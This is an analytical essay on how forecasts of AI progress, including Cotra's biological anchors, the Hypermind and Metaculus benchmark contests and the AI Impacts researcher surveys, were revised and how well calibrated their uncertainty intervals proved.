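In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI with an effect at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Her "biological anchors" method starts by estimating how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 techniques. She used six reference points from biology, including the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime and the computation all animal brains performed over the course of evolution.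 Her median estimates ranged from about 10²⁸ operations to about 10⁴¹.

She then projected how quickly better algorithms would reduce the requirement, how quickly computing would get cheaper and how much developers would be willing to spend. The probability for a given year is the share of the estimated requirements that someone could afford by then. Cold Takes' *Where AI forecasting stands today* summarizes the result as more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100, while Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* puts the median at 2052. Drawing a straight line between the Cold Takes figures for 2055 and 2100 puts the upper quartile at about 2090.

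Cotra (2022) described in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* how her view had changed since 2020, when it was close to the model's output.

| Chance of transformative AI | Date in 2020 forecast | Date in 2022 forecast | Reduction in time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2032 | 2026 | 67% |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 | 50% |
| 25% (interpolated) | 2040 | 2033 | 45% |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 | 40% |
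| 60% | 2064 | 2050 | 36% |

The later dates moved furthest in years. The span between the 10% and 60% dates shrank from 32 years to 24, and Cotra described her timelines as more concentrated than before. But each later date lost a smaller share of the time remaining, so by the relative measure her forecast became wider. The time left until the 60% date was 2.75 times the time left until the 15% date in 2020 and 3.5 times in 2022. Had she left her dates alone, the ratio would have been 3.0. (The 10% date is a less reliable starting point, because it implies that the yearly chance halves after 2026 and then more than doubles after 2030.)

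Her right tail therefore moved with the median at least as far as the 60% date. She published no upper quartile in 2022, so how far the rest of the tail moved is unknown. She wrote that if most of her reasons for expecting transformative AI soon were wrong, her probability would climb "very slowly" to 75%. Her figures for the 2040s imply a rise of one percentage point a year. At that pace, she would reach 75% in 2065, and a slower climb could leave the upper quartile near 2090, where it was in 2020.

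GPT-3 explains little of the difference between the two forecasts. Cotra did most of the work on her report between May 2019 and July 2020, finishing about a month after GPT-3's release, so her 2020 forecast doesn't show what she believed before it. She also listed her reasons for the ten-year shift in her median roughly in order of importance, and the first was that she now required less of the system she was forecasting. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could then help to automate the rest.

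Her next reason was a growing belief that such a system would not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and so would need less training. Her third reason, in which she mentioned GPT-3, was that she now gave explicit weight to simply scaling up language models to roughly the size of a brain. She had considered that possibility in 2020 but found it less salient. She listed surprisingly fast progress on benchmarks near the end and was unsure how much weight to give it. Such progress also led the forecaster Eli Lifland to revise his median in July 2022. Her last reason was a correction to her estimate of computing costs in 2020, which had been too high by a factor of nearly ten.

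Cotra also suspected social influences. She thought she might be updating too slowly because a large revision would make her earlier view look unreasonable. On the other hand, most of her friends expected AI soon, and she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and almost never that they were too short.

The largest error later found in Cotra's model was in an input that she had treated as nearly certain. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, her projections of spending and computing costs were close, but algorithms improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she had assumed. Over five years, a 30% rate cuts the computation required about fourfold, while a 200% rate cuts it about 240-fold. Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. The model used a single fixed rate of improvement for each biological reference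 point, so nearly all the uncertainty in its forecast came from uncertainty about how much computation was needed. That range was wide enough to cover five years of the error, but the error compounds every year, and the model had no allowance for it.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's path to 2030

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, made a much larger revision. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists his median for AGI as 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 in November 2020. Taken at face value, these figures show his median moving 40 years earlier in about two years.

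The first two dates, 2070 and 2050, are medians reconstructed from a single probability each. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, and in early 2020 he gave 40%. The AI Futures Project says only that these figures "maybe" imply the two dates. If the yearly chance were constant, the medians would be about 2061 and 2047, a shift of 14 years instead of 20. With a heavier right tail, the 2018 median could have been after 2100. Kokotajlo himself recorded only a rise of ten percentage points, which came before GPT-3 and was no larger than the change in the LessWrong contributor's near-term estimate on a second attempt.

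Kokotajlo's 2030 date was for the "point of no return" rather than AGI. He meant the point after which people can no longer do much to change how AI turns out. In *How can I bet on short timelines*, he gave it "something like 50% chance" of coming by 2030. It could come before AGI, in which case his median for AGI would have been later.

Even allowing for this, Kokotajlo's forecast had probably changed a lot since the start of the year, and both GPT-3 and Cotra's report had appeared in that time. He later recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing each parameter to the value he thought more accurate, and getting a median of about 2030. He believed working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he found it hard to identify the cause. A critic replied that if the same model can give 2030 or 2050, people probably start with an intuition and choose parameters to match it.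 In either case, GPT-3 could have influenced him, by making short timelines feel plausible or by changing the values he entered. But Cotra had used the same model after GPT-3's release and got 2050, so the release alone did not determine the result.

None of these entries includes quartiles, so Kokotajlo's record up to 2022 shows how his median moved but not how wide his distribution was. The AI Futures Project lists his median as 2029 in August 2021 and still 2029 in early 2022. He later wrote that things had "gone mostly as I expected" since early 2022, although his median dropped to 2027 in December 2022.

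## Benchmark forecasting contests, 2019 to 2023

Few of the forecasts from 2020 have a comparable earlier forecast, so they are poor evidence about how forecasters respond to surprise. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, set up a contest that comes closer to a controlled test. His research group asked forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, to give full probability distributions for the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. Two of the first four results were far above what the forecasters expected, and within weeks several groups made new forecasts for the same benchmarks.

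### MATH and MMLU

MATH consists of problems from mathematics contests for strong American high-school students. Answers are free-response, so guessing rarely helps. Computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90%, while the best model scored about 7% when the benchmark came out in early 2021. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones, and MATH's creators concluded that substantial progress would take new algorithms as well as greater scale. At least one person told Steinhardt's group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

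MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level. Random guessing scores about 25%, and the creators estimated expert performance at 89.8%, based on the 95th percentile of human test takers in each subject. The rules on Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, which copied Hypermind's, excluded models trained specifically on MMLU data but counted non-public models if their developers had officially reported the scores.

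The contest's other two benchmarks tested computer vision. Something Something v2 measures how well a system recognises what happens in a video, and adversarial CIFAR-10 measures how well a system classifies images altered to fool it.

### The misses of June 2022

Hypermind collected the forecasts in August and September 2021, nine to eleven months before the first results. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the two:

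| Benchmark | Median forecast | Outcome | Position in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Above the 95th percentile |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | Above the 95th percentile |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Above the median, inside the 90% interval |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Below the median, inside the 90% interval |

If the 90% intervals had been well calibrated and the results independent, two or more of the four results would have fallen outside their intervals about 5% of the time. The MATH result was also far outside its interval. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters thought even a score above 20% was extremely unlikely.

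Google's language model Minerva produced the MATH result. Google had trained it further on mathematical and technical text, prompted it to write out its reasoning in steps, and taken the most common answer from many attempts at each problem. Google announced the result on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the outcome would have been below the median forecast instead of far above it. A good forecast in 2021 would have put most of its probability near the existing record and spread a little over much higher scores, in case somebody found a method that worked.

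Owain Evans, an AI researcher, similarly argued after the results came out that few people had yet tried to build a system that did well on MATH, so the low scores were weak evidence of what a serious attempt would achieve. He gave the example of LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. He thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance, though he acknowledged the benefit of hindsight.

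Hypermind's software partly caused the narrow intervals by capping the standard deviation that forecasters could enter. The cap varied between questions. Eli Lifland, who took part, complained about the cap when he published his forecasts in 2021, before any of the results, and wanted all his forecasts to be substantially wider. After the results, he estimated a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have covered the MMLU score if the software had let him widen it. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. The cap may therefore explain the MMLU miss, but probably not the MATH miss.

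Low pay is another possible explanation. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years, or about $20 per person per question. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score in 2026, using software that didn't limit the shape of the distribution. The score of 50.3% was already at about the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast, so it would presumably have been much further into the tail of any forecast they made for 2022.

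The Hypermind forecasts for later years were also too narrow. For June 2025, the median forecast on MATH was 52%, with an interval of roughly 40% to 60%. In 2021, Steinhardt considered this very optimistic and was unsure whether his own range would have included 50%. The best score passed 60% by June 2023, two years before the forecast date. By January 2025 it was 94.8%, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021).

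### How Steinhardt forecast the next year

Steinhardt had not registered his own distribution in 2021, so in July 2022 he published one for each benchmark's June 2023 result. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) shows how he reached these forecasts, starting with an hour-long exercise with his research group.

For MATH, the group first listed possible improvements to Minerva, such as a better way to choose among its answers, and estimated how much each would add. Steinhardt's median estimate was a gain of 21 points if a large company tried, with a 25% chance of less than 14 and a 20% chance of more than 28. He then extended the past trend, which would bring the score to 85% by June 2023 if it continued at full speed. But progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a large jump. At 60% of the earlier speed, the score would reach 71%, the same as the median from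 the list of improvements.

He also estimated the chance of no significant progress. Developers had published about 1.7 record-setting language models a year since 2019. If such models appear at random at that rate, there is an 18% chance of a year without one. Major papers on mathematics seemed rarer still. He combined these figures to get a 12% chance, which he used as the lower tail of his forecast.

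The result was a median of 71%. He raised it to 73% after seeing the Metaculus median of 74%, and ended with a 10th percentile of 55% and a 90th percentile of 90%. He noted that he had underestimated progress before, but he treated this as a reason to raise the forecast. The width of this range came from combining several approaches to the question, each of which could be wrong.

For MMLU, his median forecast was 82%, with quartiles of 77% and 89%. The best score at the time was 67.5%, by DeepMind's language model Chinchilla. Minerva did much better than Chinchilla on the science and mathematics questions, so a model with the strengths of both would already have scored about 74%.

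In June 2023 the best score on MATH was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and the best score on MMLU was 86.4%, at the 66th percentile.

### Whether the intervals widened

Forecast widths are hard to compare between the rounds because the medians were so different. Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, which limits how far a forecast can spread below a median of 12.7% or above one of 82%. Measuring widths in log-odds corrects for this by stretching the scale near both limits. The log-odds of a score *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so a rise from 50% to 60% is 0.41, while a rise from 90% to 95%, which halves the number of wrong answers, is 0.75.

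The table compares how far above the median each forecast reached. All of these forecasts looked between nine months and a year ahead.

| Forecast | Median | Higher score | Chance of exceeding it | Distance in points | Distance in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Hypermind 2021 | 12.7% | 20% | Extremely low | 7.3 | 0.54 |
| MATH, Metaculus 2022 | 74% | 83% | 25% | 9 | 0.54 |
| MATH, Steinhardt 2022 | 73% | 90% | 10% | 17 | 1.20 |
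| MMLU, Hypermind 2021 | 57.1% | 67.5% | Under 5% | 10.4 | 0.44 |
| MMLU, Steinhardt 2022 | 82% | 89% | 25% | 7 | 0.57 |

In 2022, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance to a rise in MATH score, measured in log-odds, that Hypermind forecasters had thought extremely unlikely in 2021. If the Hypermind curves were roughly bell-shaped and "extremely unlikely" meant 5% at most, their upper quartile for MATH was no more than 3 points, or 0.22 in log-odds, above the median. The gap between the median and upper quartile on Metaculus was three times that limit in points and about two and a half times in log-odds.

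On MMLU, the same calculation puts Hypermind's 2021 upper quartile at most 4.3 points (0.18 in log-odds) above the median. Steinhardt's 2022 upper quartile was 7 points (0.57 in log-odds) above his median. His forecast was therefore at least 1.6 times as wide in points and three times as wide in log-odds. The 2022 forecasts covered a slightly longer period, which could explain only a small part of these increases.

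However, these comparisons are between different people. Steinhardt and the Metaculus users gave wide forecasts in 2022, but neither had given a distribution for the same benchmarks a year earlier. They may have learned from Hypermind's misses or always been better at this kind of question. Metaculus also let its users build forecasts from several overlapping curves, which Hypermind did not.

The only comparison within a single platform comes from Hypermind, whose forecasters missed again. In mid-July 2022, their median forecast for MMLU in June 2023 was 72.5%, below what a combination of two existing models would have scored. Steinhardt said publicly that this seemed too low. The forecasts stayed open for another month, but *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the result, 86.4%, was again far outside the final distribution. The result was 13.9 points above the July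 median, compared with a miss of 10.4 points the year before, and the miss was twice as large in log-odds. An interval just wide enough to cover a repeat of the first miss would still have excluded the new result.

Steinhardt judged that Hypermind's forecast for MATH was better than his own. Hypermind's forecast, which had a median of 64.1% in July, was narrower than his, and the result fell within its range. A wide forecast usually scores worse than a narrower one that also contains the result.

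It is unclear how much the Hypermind forecasters changed their distributions between the rounds. One participant asked whether the crowd's forecast for 2023 still included entries from 2021 that nobody had updated. The participant also recalled that the site displayed the current record beside each question, which may have drawn less informed forecasters towards it. Either old entries or a pull towards the current record would keep the combined forecast low and narrow, even if the active forecasters had taken the first miss seriously.

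Two good results also don't prove that Steinhardt and Metaculus gave intervals of the right width. A calibrated forecaster would see two independent outcomes both fall between the quartiles only a quarter of the time, and a forecaster whose intervals were too wide would see it more often. These two outcomes were not independent, because GPT-4 set the MMLU record and a version of GPT-4 with further training set the MATH record. If OpenAI had delayed GPT-4 until July, both scores would probably have been lower.

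A different ruling could also have changed the MATH result. The paper that set the record described another method that scored about 10 points higher, near 80%, but that method's training data broke the contest's rules. The higher score would have been at about the 70th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, so his interval included both scores.

Closing forecasts can't show whether forecasters widened their uncertainty. On Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*, the closing quartiles were 85.6% and 87.9%, and the result was 86.4%. But GPT-4's score had been public since March 2023, so the range was probably narrow because forecasters already knew the answer.

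### Machine-learning experts and superforecasters

In 2022 Steinhardt thought machine-learning researchers had probably been even more wrong than the Hypermind forecasters. He had expected slower progress on MATH than the forecasters did, and he believed most of his colleagues had expected even slower progress. Researchers had not registered forecasts, so this could be checked only against remarks made in conversation.

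A year later Steinhardt had better evidence and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had asked AI experts and superforecasters, in two stages around July and October 2022, for distributions over the best MATH and MMLU scores in 2024. The experts' median on MATH was 80%, almost the same as the 80.7% Steinhardt gave at about that time, but their 95th percentile was 95%, below his 97.5%.

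The experts' interval extends 15 percentage points above their median, and Steinhardt's forecast extends 16.8 points above his. The difference is larger in log-odds (1.56 and 2.23) because Steinhardt allowed for a system that failed on only 2.5% of the problems, half the failure rate at the upper edge of the experts' interval. He attributed the difference to practice, since most new forecasters underestimate how wide a 95% interval must be.

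The 2024 scores were not yet known when he wrote, so he used the latest Metaculus forecast, from August 2023, as a stand-in. It gave these chances that the MATH score would exceed each group's 95th percentile:

- 25% for the superforecasters
- 15% for the AI experts
- 7% for Steinhardt

A forecaster whose upper tail was right would expect 5%, but on MMLU the figures were 50% for the superforecasters and 30% for the experts. The experts did better despite their narrower distributions because their medians were higher, and a forecast with a low median needs a very long upper tail to compensate.

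The superforecasters' first-stage forecast for MATH was much worse. Their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, less than 5 points above what Minerva had already scored, because they had not taken its result into account. They raised the forecast sharply in the second stage. Some of that increase corrected for that omission, so it is hard to tell how they would have responded to a surprise they had noticed at once.

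Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself about equal at the top, followed by the AI experts, the superforecasters and Hypermind. The ranking deserves some caution because he was comparing his own forecasts with other people's, and the test of the experts relied on a later forecast by one of the competitors. Experts who agree to register forecasts may also know more about the subject than the colleagues he had talked to informally.

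### Eli Lifland's revision

Lifland wrote in *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022* (2022) that he had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU, a surprise that carried over to a forecast about AI in general. He had ranked first on the forecasting platform INFER and ninth on Metaculus, so general inexperience can't explain the miss. He thought he had overlooked how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn them to language models. He had also given too little weight to how quickly models had mastered other new language benchmarks.

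His record on Metaculus suggested that his numerical forecasts were too narrow more generally. His probabilities for yes-or-no questions were well calibrated, but too many numerical outcomes had fallen in the extreme tails of his distributions. He suggested giving a very wide curve a small weight in each forecast, to allow for things he had not thought of. This is the same remedy as keeping 2% of one's probability on a vague third model.

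Before the MATH result, his forecast for transformative AI was roughly a 10% chance by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. Afterwards he gave it about 20% by 2036 and moved his median to about 2050, "though still with a fat right tail". He gave no new figures for dates after the median, so the two forecasts can be compared only up to that point. On a straight line between his old figures, the chance reached 20% in about 2042.

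| Chance | Years away before | Years away after |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 14 |
| 50% | 38 | 28 |

The gap between these dates shrank from 18 years to 14, but the later date remained about twice as far away as the earlier one (1.9 times before, 2.0 after). The lower half of his forecast therefore moved closer, but its relative width barely changed. The upper half may have widened. If he still put the two-thirds point at 2100, that point went from twice as far away as his median to nearly three times as far.

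Lifland made a larger revision to a narrower forecast, moving his median date for an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, from 2047 to 2033. This cut the time left by more than half, while his revision for transformative AI cut it by about a quarter. The difference is reasonable because the MATH benchmark bears more directly on the Olympiad than on AI's effect on the whole economy. Lifland was less sure about the size of either revision. He called his method "very brittle" because he was adjusting by how surprised he felt and had no clear model of which abilities AI still lacked.

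A reader of the retrospective argued that Lifland should expect human-level AI sooner, because he had underestimated progress each time he missed. The reader also suggested that he rely more on general rates of technological progress, because his detailed reasoning kept failing. The reader thought these rates gave a median about 35 years away, before allowing for the speed of machine learning. Lifland agreed that the rates were useful but did not want to revise much on a few data points. An earlier review of Metaculus forecasts had found weak evidence of the opposite bias, with users expecting slightly more AI progress than occurred.

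### The wider Metaculus record

A July 2021 review covered AI questions on Metaculus, using the community prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's life. Of 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some development would happen by a given date, users expected about 17 to resolve positively, and 11 did. Of 16 numerical questions, eight results showed faster progress than predicted and eight showed slower progress, so there was no sign of bias in either direction on these questions.

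But only two of those 16 results fell inside the forecasts' interquartile range, where a calibrated forecaster would expect eight. If the questions were independent, the chance of two or fewer would be about 0.2%. Both were counts of papers published on a topic, which are easier to extrapolate than most measures of progress. The forecasts were too narrow in both directions, so moving the medians would not have fixed them. However, many of the forecasts came from only a dozen or so people and were made soon after the question opened.

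A larger set of forecasts comes from a tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. It had 111 questions, of which 69 had resolved by June 2023. Javier Prieto analysed them for Open Philanthropy in July 2023, using the forecast at the time each question closed. Metaculus computed these forecasts with a formula that gives more weight to users with better records.

Across all 69 questions, Prieto found no bias towards fast or slow progress, but forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as technology share prices, though chance could explain that error.

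The published quartiles make it possible to check the widths as well:

| Questions | Number | Below the lower quartile | Inside the quartile range | Above the upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 7 | 10 | 15 |
| All others | 37 | 16 | 21 | 0 |
| Total | 69 | 23 | 31 | 15 |

Overall, 45% of outcomes fell inside the forecasts' interquartile range, close to the 50% expected of well-calibrated forecasts. For benchmarks, the share was 31%. Two benchmark results missed the range by a few hundredths of a point, but counting them as hits would raise the share only to 38%.

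The tails were also too thin. At least 15 of the 69 outcomes fell outside the 90% intervals, about twice as many as expected. Most of these were overestimates. Of the 38 outcomes below the median forecast, 14 were below the 10th percentile, compared with about eight if the forecasts had been calibrated. The price of graphics processors was one of the worst misses, because a shortage raised it far above the trend. The benchmark underestimates were milder, and none was beyond the 97th percentile. Some outcomes are related, such as paper counts for the same field in different years, so the 69 questions provide less evidence than 69 independent ones would.

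Forecasters were too certain about COCO, a benchmark for finding objects in images, especially in their shortest-range forecast. Four months before the June 2021 deadline, their interquartile range was only 0.3 points because they expected the record to stand, even though steady improvement in earlier years made a new record unsurprising. Researchers beat the record about a month later, and the final score was at the 97th percentile of their forecast. A forecast for January 2022, made about a year ahead, had a range of 4.5 points, and the outcome was at the 93rd percentile. For February 2023, forecast 22 months ahead, the range was 5.3 points and the outcome fell near the upper quartile.

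All three questions closed between January and April 2021, before the June result, so the forecasters could not have learned from the first of these misses before making the other two forecasts. The same is true of the rest of the tournament, so it is evidence of how wide the forecasts were, but not of how forecasters changed them after a surprise.

In 2023 Metaculus defended its record on AI against a claim that its forecasts were close to chance. It reviewed 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones. It scored the yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The community prediction scored 0.207. In a simulation, a perfectly calibrated forecaster giving the same probabilities scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

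Metaculus scored numerical questions with the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the Brier score over every threshold the outcome might exceed. Lower scores are better, and the community prediction's 0.096 clearly beat the 0.172 for spreading probability evenly over the whole range. This does not mean that its intervals were wide enough, because a forecast that is much too narrow will still beat an even spread if its median is usually near the outcome.

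The score also penalizes a confident miss less than the logarithmic score does. Discussing the results, a Metaculus staff member acknowledged that the community prediction had been overconfident on the numerical AI questions where it did worst. The platform's weighted forecast made those misses worse because its formula also pushes it towards greater confidence. That adjustment improved the Brier score on the yes-or-no questions to 0.182, but on the numerical questions the weighted forecast did slightly worse than the ordinary community prediction.

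## Expert surveys and platforms around ChatGPT and GPT-4

Repeated surveys show how forecasts of human-level AI have changed, although nobody can score those forecasts yet. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group that asked AI researchers nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2022 survey closed in August, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2023 survey took place in October, seven months after GPT-4 came out. Each time, AI Impacts invited people who had recently published at leading machine-learning venues. It received 352 responses in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, with response rates between 15% and 21%.

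### How the answers become one curve

The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), closely followed the method of the earlier ones. The researchers asked half the respondents in how many years high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and the other half how likely it was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person therefore gave three points on a curve of probability against time.

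The researchers then fitted a gamma distribution, which starts at the present and has a long right tail, to each person's three points. For each future year, they averaged the probabilities from all the fitted curves with equal weights (a linear pool). The width of the combined forecast therefore includes disagreement between respondents.

A gamma distribution has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that the worst fits match two points and miss the 10% or 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%. Using curves that pass through every point hardly changes the average, because most of the original fits were acceptable. But the gamma curves can badly misstate a particular researcher's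 uncertainty.

### The shift from 2022 to 2023

Grace and colleagues tabulate all three surveys' 10% and 50% dates for HLMI and for the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Forecast | 10% date | 50% date | Years between them | Time left until 50% date ÷ time left until 10% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 36 | 5.0 |
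| HLMI, 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 31 | 5.4 |
| HLMI, 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 20 | 6.0 |
| Full automation, 2016 | 2036 | 2138 | 102 | 6.1 |
| Full automation, 2022 | 2050 | 2164 | 114 | 5.1 |
| Full automation, 2023 | 2037 | 2116 | 79 | 6.6 |

The lower half of the HLMI curve moved earlier between 2022 and 2023 without widening. Measured from 2023, the 10% date went from 6 years away to 4, and the median went from 37 years away to 24, so the time left fell by about a third in both cases. The gap between the two dates shrank from 31 years to 20, but the ratio of the time until the median to the time until the 10% date only went from 6.2 to 6.0, a change smaller than the rounding error in the dates could produce.

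The lower half of the full-automation curve did widen in relative terms. The time left until the 10% date fell by almost half, from 27 years to 14, while the time left until the median fell by a third. Far fewer people answered this question (202 in 2022 and 774 in 2023), so its early dates are less reliable.

It is unclear whether the dates after the median moved in proportion to the rest of the HLMI curve between 2022 and 2023, because there are no 2022 figures to match those for 2023. Adamczewski calculates that the 2023 curve reached 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110. Linear interpolation between the known points puts the quartiles at about 2034 and 2100, although the upper quartile is probably somewhat earlier because the curve flattens with time.

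In the published graphs, the 95% confidence band around each combined curve is thinner in 2023 than in 2022. Grace and colleagues explain that this reflects the larger sample, which makes the estimate of the average more precise. The band does not show how uncertain researchers were or how much they disagreed, so a thinner band does not mean that they converged.

The two surveys also had mostly different respondents. AI Impacts recruited from two conferences in 2022 and from six venues in 2023, though researchers from the original two had similar opinions to the rest. In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues confirm that the change in the HLMI median is too large to be a sampling accident. They report no survey after 2023, so the series stops before reasoning models arrived.

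### Little sign of GPT-3 in the 2022 survey

GPT-3 came out between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, yet the median date for HLMI moved only one year, from 2061 to 2060, and the 10% date moved four years later, from 2025 to 2029. Part of that delay is expected, because years had passed without HLMI. If the 2016 curve gave HLMI about a 6% chance of arriving by 2022, ruling out those years would move the 10% date to about 2030 and the median a few years past 2061. The 2022 dates are slightly earlier than that, so GPT-3 had at most a small effect on the average researcher's forecast.

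A survey that questioned the same people each time would be better evidence. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, were the first to recontact respondents about their forecasts of AI progress, reaching 49 people from the 2016 survey. But they ran their survey in 2019, before GPT-3. Their first-time respondents gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2060, in line with the AI Impacts surveys before and after it.

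### How much of the width is disagreement

The combined curve is wider than a typical researcher's forecast. Among the researchers whom AI Impacts asked for dates in 2023, the median raw answers for HLMI were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. The middle 80% of this typical forecast runs from 5 to 50 years away, a ratio of 10. Only the middle 60% of the combined curve runs from 8 to 87 years away, a ratio of 11.

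Much of the extra width comes from disagreement among researchers. 15% of them put a 50% chance of HLMI at 7 years away or less, and another 15% put it at 50 years or more. Few seem to have realised how far apart they were. Of 671 respondents, 44% thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, and only 10% thought they disagreed a lot.

Opinions on full automation are more polarised. Adamczewski found one large cluster of fitted probabilities for 2080 and 2100 near 0%, and another near 100%. The combined curve reaches 80% only in 2843, a date that is a poor guide to any individual's view. Some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity", which AI Impacts recorded as 100 million years.

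*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports researchers' median answers of 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of full automation. In 2023 the medians were 40, 70 and 100 years. The gap between the 10% and 90% dates fell from 150 years to 60, and the ratio between them fell from 4 to 2.5. The typical forecast narrowed by both measures, while the lower half of the combined curve became slightly wider in relative terms.

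This is weak evidence that researchers grew more confident between 2016 and 2023, despite several surprises. Only 97 people received the full-automation question in 2016, and about half of them had to give dates. People tend to choose round numbers, and the median answers for the three probabilities may come from different people. It is also unclear whether the narrowing came before or after ChatGPT.

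### The effect of wording

The way AI Impacts phrased a question affected the answers more than ChatGPT and GPT-4 seem to have. In 2023, the combined median for HLMI was 17 years away among researchers asked for dates and 34 years away among those asked for probabilities. AI Impacts had assigned researchers to the two versions at random, so the groups presumably held similar opinions. In the raw answers, the typical researcher asked for a date gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while the typical researcher asked for the probability at 20 years said 30%.

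The gap was the same size in 2022, when AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reported medians of 29 and 46 years away. Both medians therefore fell by 12 years between the surveys, which makes the shift more credible because it does not depend on the wording. Some of the apparent disagreement in the combined curve also comes from mixing two versions of the question.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks affects the forecasts even more. In 2023, the medians for HLMI, which requires machines to do every task, and full automation, which requires them to do every occupation, were 69 years apart, although one should imply the other or come close to it. The full-automation question came after several questions about particular jobs, which may have drawn attention to obstacles. It also lacked the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption.

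If rewording a question can move the median by decades, many respondents probably have no settled probability distribution. Their stated intervals then leave out the error that comes from how AI Impacts worded the question. For this reason, Adamczewski combines answers about tasks and occupations into a single forecast, using the median probability for each year instead of the mean. The combined forecast gives a probability of 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski recommends reporting the 20% and 80% dates and never the median alone.

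### Milestone forecasts and what happened

AI Impacts also asked about 32 narrower milestones, some of which AI has since reached. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compared these forecasts with what had happened and found that the 2016 respondents had done well. Their median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six others. Only one outcome fell outside the range between their 10% and 90% dates. They had been 90% sure that AI would by then beat the best humans at the video game *Angry Birds*, and it had not.

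The 2022 respondents did much worse. Nine milestones arrived before their median dates and none arrived late. The respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving that soon. Three of the milestones had happened before the survey, including a poker program's victory over champions in 2019, for which the median forecast was 2027. ChatGPT reached five more within months, though the respondents had expected these to take between four and ten years.

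This record exaggerates how poor the 2022 forecasts were. About a year after a survey, AI can have reached some milestones early, but few can be late yet. It is fairer to consider all 32 milestones. If the forecasts are well calibrated, AI should eventually reach about three of them before their 10% dates. Eight is still too many, but one system was responsible for most of the eight, so they were not separate surprises. When a question asked about something AI could already do, some respondents may also have assumed they had misunderstood it.

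The 2016 forecasts may look better than they were. Alexander used the median of the researchers' answers, which was 2023 for AI writing a good high-school history essay, the same year he judged that it could. The date from the combined curve published in 2017 was 2026.

Alexander attributes the decline to many researchers choosing a number of years that sounds right for an easy, medium or hard problem, whatever the current date. In 2016, five to ten years sounded right for medium problems, and many of them were that far away. In 2022 it still sounded right, but AI had already solved them or was about to. The median milestone date moved three years later between the surveys, half of the six years it would have moved if forecasters had kept giving the same number of years. Someone who forecasts this way barely registers a surprise, so they don't widen their intervals in response.

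In the 2023 survey, conducted after ChatGPT's release, 21 of the 32 milestone dates were earlier than in 2022 and 11 were later. The average change was only one year.

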